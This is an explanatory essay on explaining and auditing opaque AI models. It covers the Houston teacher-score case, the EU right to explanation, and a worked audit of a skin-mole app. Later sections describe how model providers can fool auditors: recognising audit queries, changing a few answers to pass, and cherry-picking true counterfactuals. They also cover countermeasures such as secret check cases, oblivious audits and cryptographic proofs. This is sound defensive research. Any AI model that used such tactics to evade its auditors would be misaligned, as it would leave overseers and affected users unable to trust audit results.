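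SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. Each teacher got a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to her. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to, and that teachers could not replicate their own scores. The teachers' expert witness also failed to replicate the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

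Access to one teacher's records would not have been enough to reconstruct that teacher's score, because every score depended on the results of other teachers' students. The district told teachers that once the analysis was complete, it could not recalculate one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's report.

The teachers argued that this violated the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. A public employer that dismisses a teacher with a protected contract must explain why in enough detail for her to show any error. Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory's samples had been destroyed and the controllers could not have them retested. Smith thought the teachers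 had an even stronger case in one respect, because anyone with a urine sample can repeat a drug test, while nobody outside SAS could recalculate an EVAAS score.

The district replied that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to replicate a score to the last decimal place. Smith pointed out that a difference of one hundredth could change a teacher's rating. The district also called the score just one factor that a hearing officer might consider. Smith found that impossible to believe, given the district's policy of removing teachers with low scores. But he did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy.

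The teachers lost their other three claims. Smith held that the district could rationally use EVAAS even if it was a blunt tool, and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. He also rejected the claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and that it violated equal protection. The surviving claim concerned whether SAS had applied its method correctly to the right data. Even a teacher who had reproduced her score exactly would not have known from that whether the method measured good teaching.

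Smith had only refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, and the trial never took place. Education Week (2017) reported in October that the district had settled, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as grounds for firing teachers. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

The American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement* describes the terms more narrowly, as barring the district from dismissing teachers over value-added scores that the teachers cannot independently test or challenge. The district could therefore return to such scores if it found a supplier that allowed proper checks, although the president of the local union said that none of the district's contractors was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

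### Are people owed reasons?

The Houston ruling was about protecting teachers from mistakes. Some philosophers think institutions owe people reasons even when the decision is correct, and Buijsman summarises several of their arguments.

Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to represent their own interests in a system of rules. Someone who knows how a lender decides can prepare before she applies, for example by paying off a particular debt. If the lender turns her down, she can look for a mistake or an unfair rule and hold someone to account for it. Both uses can lead to better decisions, but Vredenburgh emphasizes people's ability to do this for themselves.

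Seth Lazar argues that AI systems strengthen some people's power over others and create new kinds of power, all of which needs procedural legitimacy and proper authority. Without explanations, the people subject to this power cannot keep it in check. He would object to an unexplained system even if its power were always used for the common good.

These arguments are strongest when an institution makes a decision about someone else. They are much weaker for a woman who chooses to check her own mole at home with an app, because nobody is exercising power over her and she has nobody to persuade. She mainly needs the label to be right. If her health insurer refused to pay for a dermatologist because the app had labelled the mole harmless, both arguments would apply.

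Buijsman discusses less demanding alternatives to explanations, including one of his own, in which institutions would publish a system's goals, error rates and biases, and show how well human oversight and appeals work. People could then object to the system as a whole, but he acknowledges that this would not help much with a single decision. A loan applicant may agree with the lender about every fact in her file and still think the lender drew the wrong conclusion, but she can't dispute its reasoning without seeing it.

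He considers a scheme by Henin and Le Métayer in which she could propose a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal, and the institution would test it against its own. But with an opaque model, nobody knows exactly where the existing line is. She might find another model that would have accepted her, though that alone would not show that it was better.

A common objection, which London raised about medicine, is that this holds AI to a higher standard than people. A loan officer, for example, may dislike an applicant's manner and later find a respectable reason for turning him down. Buijsman replies that other people can still judge the reasons someone gives, even imperfect ones. He thinks people probably make the effort to explain important decisions because doing so improves the decisions.

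This reply seems right, but it supports demanding something more modest than a faithful account of what happened in the network. When an insurer writes that a policy excludes cosmetic treatment, the patient can argue that removing her mole was not cosmetic without knowing what the employee who denied her claim was thinking. If the stated ground is wrong, the insurer has to pay or find another ground, which she can also dispute. A company that uses an opaque model could meet the same standard by stating a ground other than the model's low score and agreeing to reverse the decision if that ground fails.

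### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman similarly thinks an institution may use an opaque model for important decisions if people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. He therefore advises against systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, such as a risk score that a doctor can only accept or overrule.

One of his examples is a system for patients who may have sepsis. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, without predicting whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand. They can use those results to explain the diagnosis to a colleague or patient, even if nobody knows why the system suggested a particular test.

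In another example, a health insurer uses a model to score each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without the model's help, and is told only that these are complicated cases. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from the employee who rejected it, while people whose claims are paid are unlikely to demand one.

This arrangement leaves the model with more influence than the explanations show. Suppose employees wrongly reject 10% of the valid claims they see. If the model refers 20% of valid claims from one group of customers and 50% from another, the company wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims from the first group and 5% from the second. Every rejected customer can get a reason from a person, but none could learn from it that the model made wrongful rejection two and a half times as likely for the second group. The company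 would have to compare referral rates to discover this.

The insurance example also depends on one output doing no harm to the person who receives it. If a family doctor refers every mole that the app flags and a specialist takes a biopsy, the specialist can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the app. But if the doctor sends a patient home because the app labelled her mole harmless, the doctor has no later test to cite in explaining that decision. The doctor would have to examine the mole and give her own reasons, which would remove much of the benefit of using the app. Buijsman's proposal therefore works much better for "suspicious" labels than for "harmless" ones.

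### The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means.

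A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly. The firm disclosed nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had done enough. The information the customer did receive suggested that her credit standing was very good, contrary to the assessment that led to the refusal.

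When she challenged the city authority's decision, a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. This included her data, the mathematical formula and the value the firm had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. Similarly, in Houston, checking one person's score required other people's data.

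The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. On 27 February 2025 the judges held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The firm also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had sent her.

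This kind of explanation is a counterfactual, so it has the weakness that Goethals and colleagues found, which is that a provider can often choose among several true ones. It is also hard to provide long after the decision unless the company can still run the version of the model it used. The judgment does not prescribe what companies must store, but a company that has kept neither the old model nor its settings will struggle to show what it "actually applied".

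Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets limited what it had to disclose. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the protected information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In Houston, the judge left the trade secrets protected and objected to the district's use of the scores. The European approach lets an authority or court check the company's explanation, though the customer may have to trust that check. The national court still had to decide the dispute itself, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the judgment.

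The right covers more decisions than the word "solely" suggests. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's note, describes an earlier 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone. The same rule might apply to the insurer that refused to pay for a dermatologist because of the app's label, but probably not to a label that the woman is free to ignore.

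Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article specifies what each log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, so a provider might comply without being able to reproduce every output.

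Article 86, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation if they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to Buijsman's proposal, because the explanation concerns the decision and need not describe the network's calculations. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help.

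In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of the AI Act's duties in a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which left the GDPR unchanged.

| Duty | Where it applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation under GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions based solely on automated processing | In force |
| Logs under AI Act Article 12 | Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
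| Logs under AI Act Article 12 | Products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |
| Explanation under AI Act Article 86 | Most uses listed in Annex III | Unclear |

The uncertainty about Article 86 comes from its place in the Act. The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Article 12. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. For now, if a fully automated system refuses someone a loan, they have a safer claim under the GDPR.

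Systems already on the market before the new dates are also exempt, and can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements as long as their design does not change significantly. A model that its provider retrains every few months could lose this exemption if retraining counts as a significant change.

The mole app would probably count as a medical device, which the National Law Review lists among the products with the later deadline. If the app is high-risk under the Act on that basis, its provider will have to keep logs from August 2028. Patients will not have a right to an explanation under Article 86, because that article covers only Annex III systems. The provider must keep the logs for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. A provider that kept them only for the minimum could already have deleted them when the woman's melanoma was found, eight months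 after the app had labelled it harmless.

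## Auditing a model whose provider may mislead

An investigator who wants to reconstruct the woman's March label depends on the provider for the weights and the logs. A provider that expects a lawsuit has a reason to hand over versions that make it look better. An outsider can avoid relying on these records by submitting photos to the app and checking the labels it returns. But the provider's system still produces those labels, so the outsider needs some way to tell whether ordinary users would get the same results.

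### An audit by queries

Suppose a regulator suspects that the app misses more melanomas on dark skin than on light skin. An auditor with query access could check this in four steps:

1. Choose the inputs. She collects 400 photos of melanomas confirmed by biopsy, 200 on light skin and 200 on dark skin.
2. Collect the outputs. She submits every photo and records the label.
3. Estimate the property. The app flags 180 of the melanomas on light skin (90%) and 150 of those on dark skin (75%), a gap of 15 percentage points.
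4. Compare it with a threshold. The regulator tolerates a gap of 5 points, so the app fails.

With 200 photos in each group, the true gap is plausibly between about 8 and 22 points, and that whole range is above the threshold. The result applies only to photos like the ones she submitted.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups in the share of people given a particular label. Since every photo in this audit shows a melanoma, the gap is also a difference in sensitivity, and the paper's formulas apply to it directly.

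### What more access adds

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least query access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the system they are auditing. Auditors can also use it without knowing how the model works. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors can scrutinise a system much more closely if they also have its weights, or the code, data and documents behind it.

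| Access | What the auditor of the mole app could learn | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the app labels the photos she submits | Why it does so, and whether users get the same labels |
| Weights | Which parts of a photo affect the score, and where the network is likely to fail | Whether users' photos go to this network |
| Code, data and documents | Which kinds of skin the training photos show, and what the provider's own tests found | How the network behaves on new photos, unless she can also run it |

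More access makes auditing by queries more efficient. If the auditor finds that the training data contains hardly any melanomas on the soles of the feet, she knows which photos to submit next. She can also compute her own heatmaps instead of accepting the provider's.

Cen and Alur write that the results of a query audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the provider gives auditors the same answers as everyone else.

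### One user with one explanation

A single user is in a much weaker position than an auditor. *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares her to someone a bouncer has turned away from a club. Suppose the club's real rule is to refuse people over 60 who are in disguise. The bouncer tells a disguised 62-year-old that the club refuses anyone in disguise. She is in disguise and he did refuse her, so everything she can check is consistent with what he said.

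The same problem arises for any model that gives one of two answers. The provider may legitimately use some of the model's inputs and wants to hide the others. Exactly half of all possible rules that use only the legitimate inputs give the answer this user received, because each rule has a counterpart that always gives the opposite answer. So some legitimate rule always fits her case. A false explanation can therefore be word for word what an honest provider would have sent, and she cannot tell the two apart by reading it.

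People can learn more from two cases than from one. If the 62-year-old sees a disguised 49-year-old walk in, she knows that the disguise was not the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an *incoherent pair*, two inputs with the same legitimate features but different decisions. Every model that uses hidden features has at least one such pair. Two people could submit the same photo file to the mole app from different accounts. If they got different labels, and neither chance nor an update had caused the difference, the app would be using something besides the photo.

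To find out how rare these pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to predict the credit risk of 1,000 German bank customers, each described by 24 features. They then gave customers other customers' values for four sensitive features, including age and whether the person was a foreigner. Replacing all four changed the label in 4.25% of cases on average, and replacing only the feature for sex and status changed it in 0.27%. They calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one. (If every pair had the average chance of being incoherent, about 107 and 1,700 would be enough.)

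Few individuals would submit that many applications, but a regulator or a consumer group could. Le Merrer and Trédan are more pessimistic, because many systems use far more than 24 features and failing to find a pair does not prove that none exists. An earlier version of their paper, *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), adds that a service can limit the number of queries it accepts, which may stop testers before they find anything.

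### Pooling many users' explanations

Users could also pool their photos, labels and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases they would need. It treats a single-case explanation as a simple rule together with a region of similar inputs where the rule is supposed to match the model, such as "among moles like yours, the app flags those with an irregular border". Users can test this rule only if the pool contains other moles from that region, whose labels they can compare with the rule's predictions.

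Call an explanation bad if its rule gives the wrong label for more than a share $\gamma$ of the cases in its region. The users want to estimate what share of explanations are bad. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error they will accept in this estimate, and let $\lambda$ be the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that however the users analyse their pool, there are models for which they will get the estimate wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases $n$ satisfies

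$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, $1/\varepsilon^2 + 1/(\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ cases are enough. When $\varepsilon$ is small, both numbers grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so explanations that cover regions half the size take about twice as many cases to check.

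If each explanation covers one mole in 1,000, a pool of 100,000 moles will contain about 100 from each region. If each covers one in a billion, the pool will almost certainly contain no other mole from the woman's region.

Regions can become this small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with $d$ inputs in which the cases lie on three nested spheres and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any explanation that fits a linear rule to a ball around it either mislabels at least a sixth of the ball's cases or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all cases. With 10 inputs, that limit is about one case in 20,000, and with 20 inputs it is less than one in a billion.

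This example is artificial, and they did not measure $\lambda$ for real heatmaps, but they argue that it must be tiny because a pixel-by-pixel heatmap describes one picture and would hardly predict the label of any other. Their theorems do not cover SHAP, because a Shapley value does not come with a region. They also accept that pooling can work for some explanations of tabular data with few columns, so their conclusion that groups of users are "never" in a position to guarantee trust is too strong.

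The theorems also assume that users pool whatever cases they happen to have. An auditor who can choose her inputs could fill the woman's region by submitting slightly altered versions of her photo. The auditor would have to keep the photos realistic and would again depend on the provider to answer honestly. Explanations that pass this check can still mislead, for example when the provider has picked one true counterfactual from among many.

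### When the provider recognises the auditor

Regulators often announce their audits, and companies can sometimes recognise unannounced ones. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library, then deleted the scam ads those searches would find. According to the report, this cost less than checking advertisers systematically. A provider can also mislead auditors by accident. Facebook once gave researchers data with a large error, which undermined studies they had already published.

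A provider may need to change only a few answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues show that it has to change at least $(d-t)\,n_{\min}$ answers, where $d$ is the true gap, $t$ is the tolerated gap and $n_{\min}$ is the number of photos in the smaller group. In the audit of 400 melanomas, that is $(0.15-0.05)\times 200 = 20$. If the gap were only one point over the limit, two changed answers could be enough.

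The auditor can protect herself with check cases, photos for which she already knows what the app tells ordinary users. She might submit them from ordinary phones before the audit and then include them among the 400. If the app's answer to any of them has changed, she has caught the provider. The chance of this is

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k},$$

where $n$ is the number of photos in the audit, $m$ is the number of changed answers, $k$ is the number of check cases, and $q$ is the probability that a check case looks like any other photo to the provider. Suppose that $n = 400$, $m = 20$ and $q = 0.8$. Each check case then has a 4% chance of exposing the provider. Five check cases expose it 18% of the time, and fifty expose it 87% of the time. If the provider changes only two answers, even fifty check cases expose it only 18% of the time.

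If she can submit all 400 photos from ordinary phones, she does not need the announced audit. This is feasible for a consumer app but much harder for a system that only hospitals or banks can query.

Comparing the app's answers with the true diagnoses would not expose a provider that misleads the auditor in this audit. Every photo shows a melanoma, so a provider that hides the cancers its app misses gives the auditor more correct labels than its users get.

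*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies this kind of comparison in general. The auditor has her own labelled dataset and calls the provider dishonest if its answers differ from her labels by more than a limit $\tau$. Her chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on $\delta$, the distance between her labels and the nearest set of answers that would count as fair. That chance is zero when $\delta$ is zero and rises to 1 as $\delta$ approaches $\tau$. In the melanoma audit, the correct label is "suspicious" for every photo in both groups, so $\delta$ is zero.

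They also prove that the dataset protects the auditor only if she keeps it secret. A provider that knows which answers she would find plausible can always give answers that look both fair and honest.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the approach on American census data and photos of celebrities. Providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to recognise whether a celebrity was smiling, the amount they could hide fell to zero as the auditor used more data. In the other three settings shown, they could still hide some of the difference even when the auditor used up to 5,000 cases. Recognising a smile is easy, so good models agree and the auditor can set a strict limit on disagreement. Skin lesions are much harder to classify, so the auditor has to tolerate more disagreement and a dishonest provider can hide more.

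### Hiding the auditor's questions

Godinot and colleagues propose an *oblivious* audit, in which the provider does not learn which answers the auditor uses. For the mole app it would go as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidates, say 2,000 photos of melanomas.
2. The provider labels all of them and sends the auditor a short code computed from the labels. If it changed a label later, the code would no longer match.
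3. The auditor picks 400 photos at random and retrieves only their labels, without revealing which ones she picked.
4. She calculates the gap and compares it with the threshold as before.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a one in the position she wants and zeros everywhere else. The provider's computer multiplies the encrypted list by the table of labels, without decrypting the list, and the auditor decrypts the result. Retrieving a label from a one-gigabyte table took about 0.12 seconds.

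The oblivious audit helps because the provider does not know which 400 of the 2,000 photos will count. If half of the photos show dark skin, the provider has to change 100 answers across the full set, instead of 20 among the 400, to reduce a gap of 15 points to 5. This alone does not make detection more likely, because the chance of detection depends on the share of answers changed, which is 5% in both cases. But a provider that leaves a gap of exactly 5 points in the full set would still fail about half the time, because the random sample might show a larger gap. To pass more reliably, it has to change more answers. Closing the gap completely takes 150 changes and raises the chance that five check cases expose the provider from 18% to 27%.

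In calculations by Godinot and colleagues, oblivious audits often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation. For data on reoffending, with race as the protected attribute, 20 check cases detected manipulation 60% of the time in an oblivious audit and 37% in an ordinary one. This result depends on how much of its gap the provider is assumed to hide. It had to hide half in the ordinary audit, but their figures imply that it closed the whole gap in the oblivious one, which by itself doubles the share of changed answers. Their theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with high probability, but a provider might pass with fewer.

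Detection also remained very unlikely when one group was small. In a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, fifty check cases exposed the provider in 1.5% of ordinary audits and 2.8% of oblivious ones. Because the provider knows the candidates, good results on them show little about other photos unless the candidates are representative.

### After the certificate

An honest audit does not stop the provider from changing the model the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse the gap could become if the new model only had to agree with the old one on the audited cases. They assume a fixed collection of cases, of which the auditor can check $B$. Let $N$ be the number of cases whose labels the company could change to widen the gap, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. However the auditor chooses her cases, the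 gap can grow by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

if $N$ is larger than $B$. Suppose that the collection contains 10,000 melanomas, half of them on dark skin, and the app flags 80% in each group. A company could widen the gap by flagging the 1,000 that it missed on light skin and missing the 4,000 that it flagged on dark skin, so $N$ is 5,000. An audit of 400 cases leaves room for a gap of $4{,}600/5{,}000$, or 92 percentage points. An audit of 2,000 leaves room for 60.

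The calculation assumes that the company wants the largest possible gap, which no sensible company would, and that it can make its model give any label to any unaudited case. The gap grew less when Verma and colleagues used ordinary models. A second audit with 400 fresh photos would immediately expose a gap of 92 points. Their result is therefore a better argument for repeating audits than for abandoning them.

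### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Auditors would need to repeat their work less often if providers could prove that they were still running the audited model. One cryptographic tool for this is a *commitment*, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code does not reveal the weights, and the provider cannot later find different weights that match it.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines commitments with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. When a user submits a case, the provider returns the label, a LIME explanation and a proof, which the user's software checks against the commitment.

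A valid proof shows that the provider used the committed weights for both the label and the explanation, and followed the LIME procedure. LIME works on random variations of the input, so a dishonest provider might pick convenient ones. To prevent this, the user and the provider each contribute a random number, and the variations depend on both. LIME then fits its weighted sum. The proof checks that the result is close to the best possible one, which takes less computation than repeating the fitting.

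Yadav and colleagues tested the system on tables with 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, with fewer than a thousand weights in total, and their other models were forests of five or six decision trees. For the networks, each proof took up to about a minute and a half to generate on a server with 64 processors. The proof was only about 13 kilobytes and took about 0.12 seconds to check. For a variant that finds the nearest case with the opposite label and explains that case instead of the original, each proof took almost five minutes.

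Image classifiers usually have millions of weights, and the proof has to cover the model's output for every variation that LIME uses, which was 300 in this experiment. These times aren't enough to estimate how long a proof for the mole app would take, but it would probably be far too long for someone waiting for a label.

The proof would stop a provider from taking its explanations from a different model, but it would not show that LIME describes the model faithfully. The explanations in the experiment listed only five features, so a hidden reason that ranked sixth would be left out even if the proof were valid. Yadav and colleagues also point out that a provider could train the model to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. Ruling that out would take a separate proof about the training. A provider can also commit to an inaccurate model, so someone still has to test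 whether the app finds melanomas.

Secure hardware usually takes less computation than a proof, because the chip runs the network in the ordinary way. Some chips have a protected area that computes a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded into it, then signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. This is called *attestation*. The user's phone can compare the signed fingerprint with one that an auditor has published. But the user has to trust the manufacturer, as Godinot and colleagues point out, and anyone who breaks the chip's protection could forge the result. Like a commitment, attestation identifies the model but doesn't show whether it is any good.

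### Relying on someone else's audit

The woman with the mole will not do any of this herself. She can rely on a certifier, as Schmidt and Blatt suggest, but some passing audits may deserve much more trust than others. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* concludes that people can interpret an audit properly only if they know what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

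| Who audited the app, and how | What she can conclude |
|---|---|
| The provider tested it on photos that it chose | Little, unless she already trusts the provider |
| Researchers submitted photos as ordinary users | How that version treated ordinary users, within the limits of the sample |
| A regulator announced an audit and used a special connection | How the app answered the regulator, and perhaps how it answers users if there were enough secret check cases |
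| An auditor inspected and tested the weights and published their fingerprint, which the app can show that it matches | That the audited network produced her label, if she trusts the auditor and the proof or the chip |

The researchers in the second row may give her better evidence than the regulator in the third, even though the regulator has more authority. The researchers' main weakness is usually that they have too few photos. Shah and Agarwal used 102, far too few to detect a small gap in performance between two kinds of skin.

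A user who relies on an audit also needs to know which version of the model the auditor tested. The provider may have changed the network on its server without changing the version number, so a matching number is not enough. A fingerprint of the weights would reveal such a change, but not a change to a threshold stored elsewhere, so the auditor should record the threshold too.

Finally, the audit has to measure what she cares about. An app that misses 40% of melanomas on every kind of skin would pass the regulator's test because its miss rate is the same for all of them.

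## Explaining and auditing a model that runs on the user's device

Suppose the mole app's network runs on the woman's own phone. If the app still labels her photo in flight mode, it must be doing the calculation on the phone. Running the network there removes some of an auditor's problems. She can submit as many photos as she likes, the provider cannot send her special answers from its server, and she can keep a copy of the old version when the app is updated.

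Running a model on the user's device also creates new problems. A phone has less memory and power than a server, and a microcontroller, the small chip inside a sensor or handheld device, has far less than a phone. The provider also has no central log unless the app sends back its results. If one version turns out to miss melanomas, the provider may not be able to find out which users it wrongly reassured.

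### Having the network without being able to read it

Developers often encrypt or obfuscate on-device models to prevent theft, as *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) describes. For that study, experienced developers had to search for the hidden models by hand, and the tools for analysing iPhone apps were more limited than those for Android.

In *Impressively Scary* (2025), researchers extracted models from Instagram and TikTok. They had to *root* an Android phone, which means removing the manufacturer's limits on what the owner can access, then turn the apps' code back into a readable form and watch it run. They still had limited insight into how the models worked or why the apps collected the information they did.

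Even if the file were unprotected, the network would be no easier for the woman to understand, so having it on her phone mainly lets her query it as often as she likes.

### How long an explanation takes

The time an explanation takes depends mostly on how often the method has to run the network. If one run takes 50 milliseconds, a method that needs 1,000 runs takes

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05\ \text{s} = 50\ \text{s}.$$

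Fifty milliseconds per classification is realistic for a small computer. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) reports just under 60 milliseconds per video frame for a compressed classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Microcontrollers are slower. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) reports 152.7 milliseconds for a picture only 96 pixels wide, so an explanation that needs 1,000 runs would take more than two and a half minutes. The paper also cites measurements showing that power consumption on such chips hardly varied across 400 small image classifiers, so an explanation that takes 1,000 times as long as a label should use roughly 1,000 times as much energy.

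The choice of software library also affects how long an explanation takes. According to *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026), an optimised library ran networks on microcontrollers 10 to 20 times faster than a standard one, and didn't run out of memory in cases where the standard one did. A speed-up of that size would cut a 50-second explanation to between 2.5 and 5 seconds.

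A class activation map (CAM) avoids the repeated runs. Many small networks end by averaging each filter's responses over a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells, and adding up the averages with a weight for each filter. If $A_k(i,j)$ is the response of filter $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ is that filter's weight for the label, the map's value in the cell is

$$M(i,j) = \sum_k w_k\,A_k(i,j).$$

The network's raw score for the label is the average of the 49 values plus a constant. The network has already computed the responses, so making the map takes only tens of thousands of extra multiplications, far fewer than running the network again. But each response also depends on the surrounding parts of the photo, so the evidence behind a high value in one cell may lie partly outside that cell.

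The table compares this with other methods at 50 milliseconds per run. The integrated gradients figure is based on 50 steps and a backward calculation that takes twice as long as a forward one.

| Method | Runs of the network | Time | Extra memory | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 1 | About 0.05 s | The last layer's responses | Those responses and the final weights |
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a short backward calculation | Slightly more | The last layer's responses and gradients | Weights, and software that computes gradients |
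| Integrated gradients | 50 forward and 50 backward | About 7.5 s | Responses from every layer | Weights, and software that computes gradients |
| LIME | About 1,000 | About 50 s | Little during the runs, more for the final fit | Queries only |
| SHAP | Often several thousand | Minutes | Similar to LIME | Queries and reference photos |
| Checking a given counterfactual | 1 | 0.05 s | None | Queries only |

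A phone that only has to produce a label can overwrite each layer's outputs once the next layer has used them. Integrated gradients uses much more memory because its backward calculation needs those outputs again.

Generating explanations can exhaust a desktop computer's memory too. In *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026), researchers kept running out of memory when making detailed heatmaps on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes. They solved this by rewriting the program to discard intermediate results as it ran.

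### Choosing an explanation for a microcontroller

Dehghani and colleagues, whose heatmap tests on skin lesions were described earlier, designed a procedure for choosing an explanation method for a microcontroller. They assumed a chip with 512 kilobytes of working memory. The system and the compact MobileNetV3-Small network used 328 kilobytes, leaving 184 for explanations.

Two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each proposed up to five methods for three sets of priorities: clinical quality, low cost, and a balance of the two. Fixed rules then removed methods that the chip could not run. A program dropped any remaining variant if another was at least as good on fidelity, stability and estimated cost, and better on at least one of them. GPT-4.1 mini made the final choice from the variants that were left, called the *Pareto front*.

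It chose the plain class activation map for all three sets of priorities. This map had the highest fidelity and the lowest estimated cost, and needed about 28 kilobytes of extra memory. For the low-cost and balanced priorities, GPT-4.1 mini also picked a version that turns each cell on or off. That version was slightly more stable (about 0.85 against 0.82) but had lower fidelity (0.73 against 0.94).

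For clinical use, the rules required GPT-4.1 mini to choose the variant with the highest fidelity and specified how to break ties, which left the language model no choice. The team's catalogue already listed Grad-CAM as unsuitable for the chip, so the study excluded it by assumption. All 67 variants came from a single run of the network, so the study can't show how much fidelity is lost by avoiding slower methods such as LIME. The Pareto front also included the nearly blank maps described earlier, because they were perfectly stable.

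Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that they timed the methods on their own computer rather than on a microcontroller, and that they did not measure energy use. They also leave review by medical experts to future work. I would add that the map is coarse. The photo is 224 pixels wide, so each of the seven cells in a row covers 32 pixels. A mole 100 pixels across spans about three cells, barely enough to separate its border from its centre.

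### Explanations from a nearby server

A device could instead ask a more powerful computer nearby, such as one in the same clinic, for an explanation. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (Singh and Roy, 2026) proposes a server that stores and reuses explanations. For each request, the server looks for an explanation stored for a similar input with the same label. If the network has changed since that explanation was stored, the server first tests it on 15 slightly altered inputs, whereas a new LIME explanation would need 1,000 or more.

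The reported tests used three kinds of small computer, with tasks from factory inspection, driving and patient monitoring. An explanation took an average of 42 milliseconds from a nearby server with stored explanations, 68 from a nearby server without them, 95 from a distant server and 127 on the device itself. The nearby server could reuse a stored explanation for 72% of requests, and its checks detected 95.5% of the explanations that an update had made invalid.

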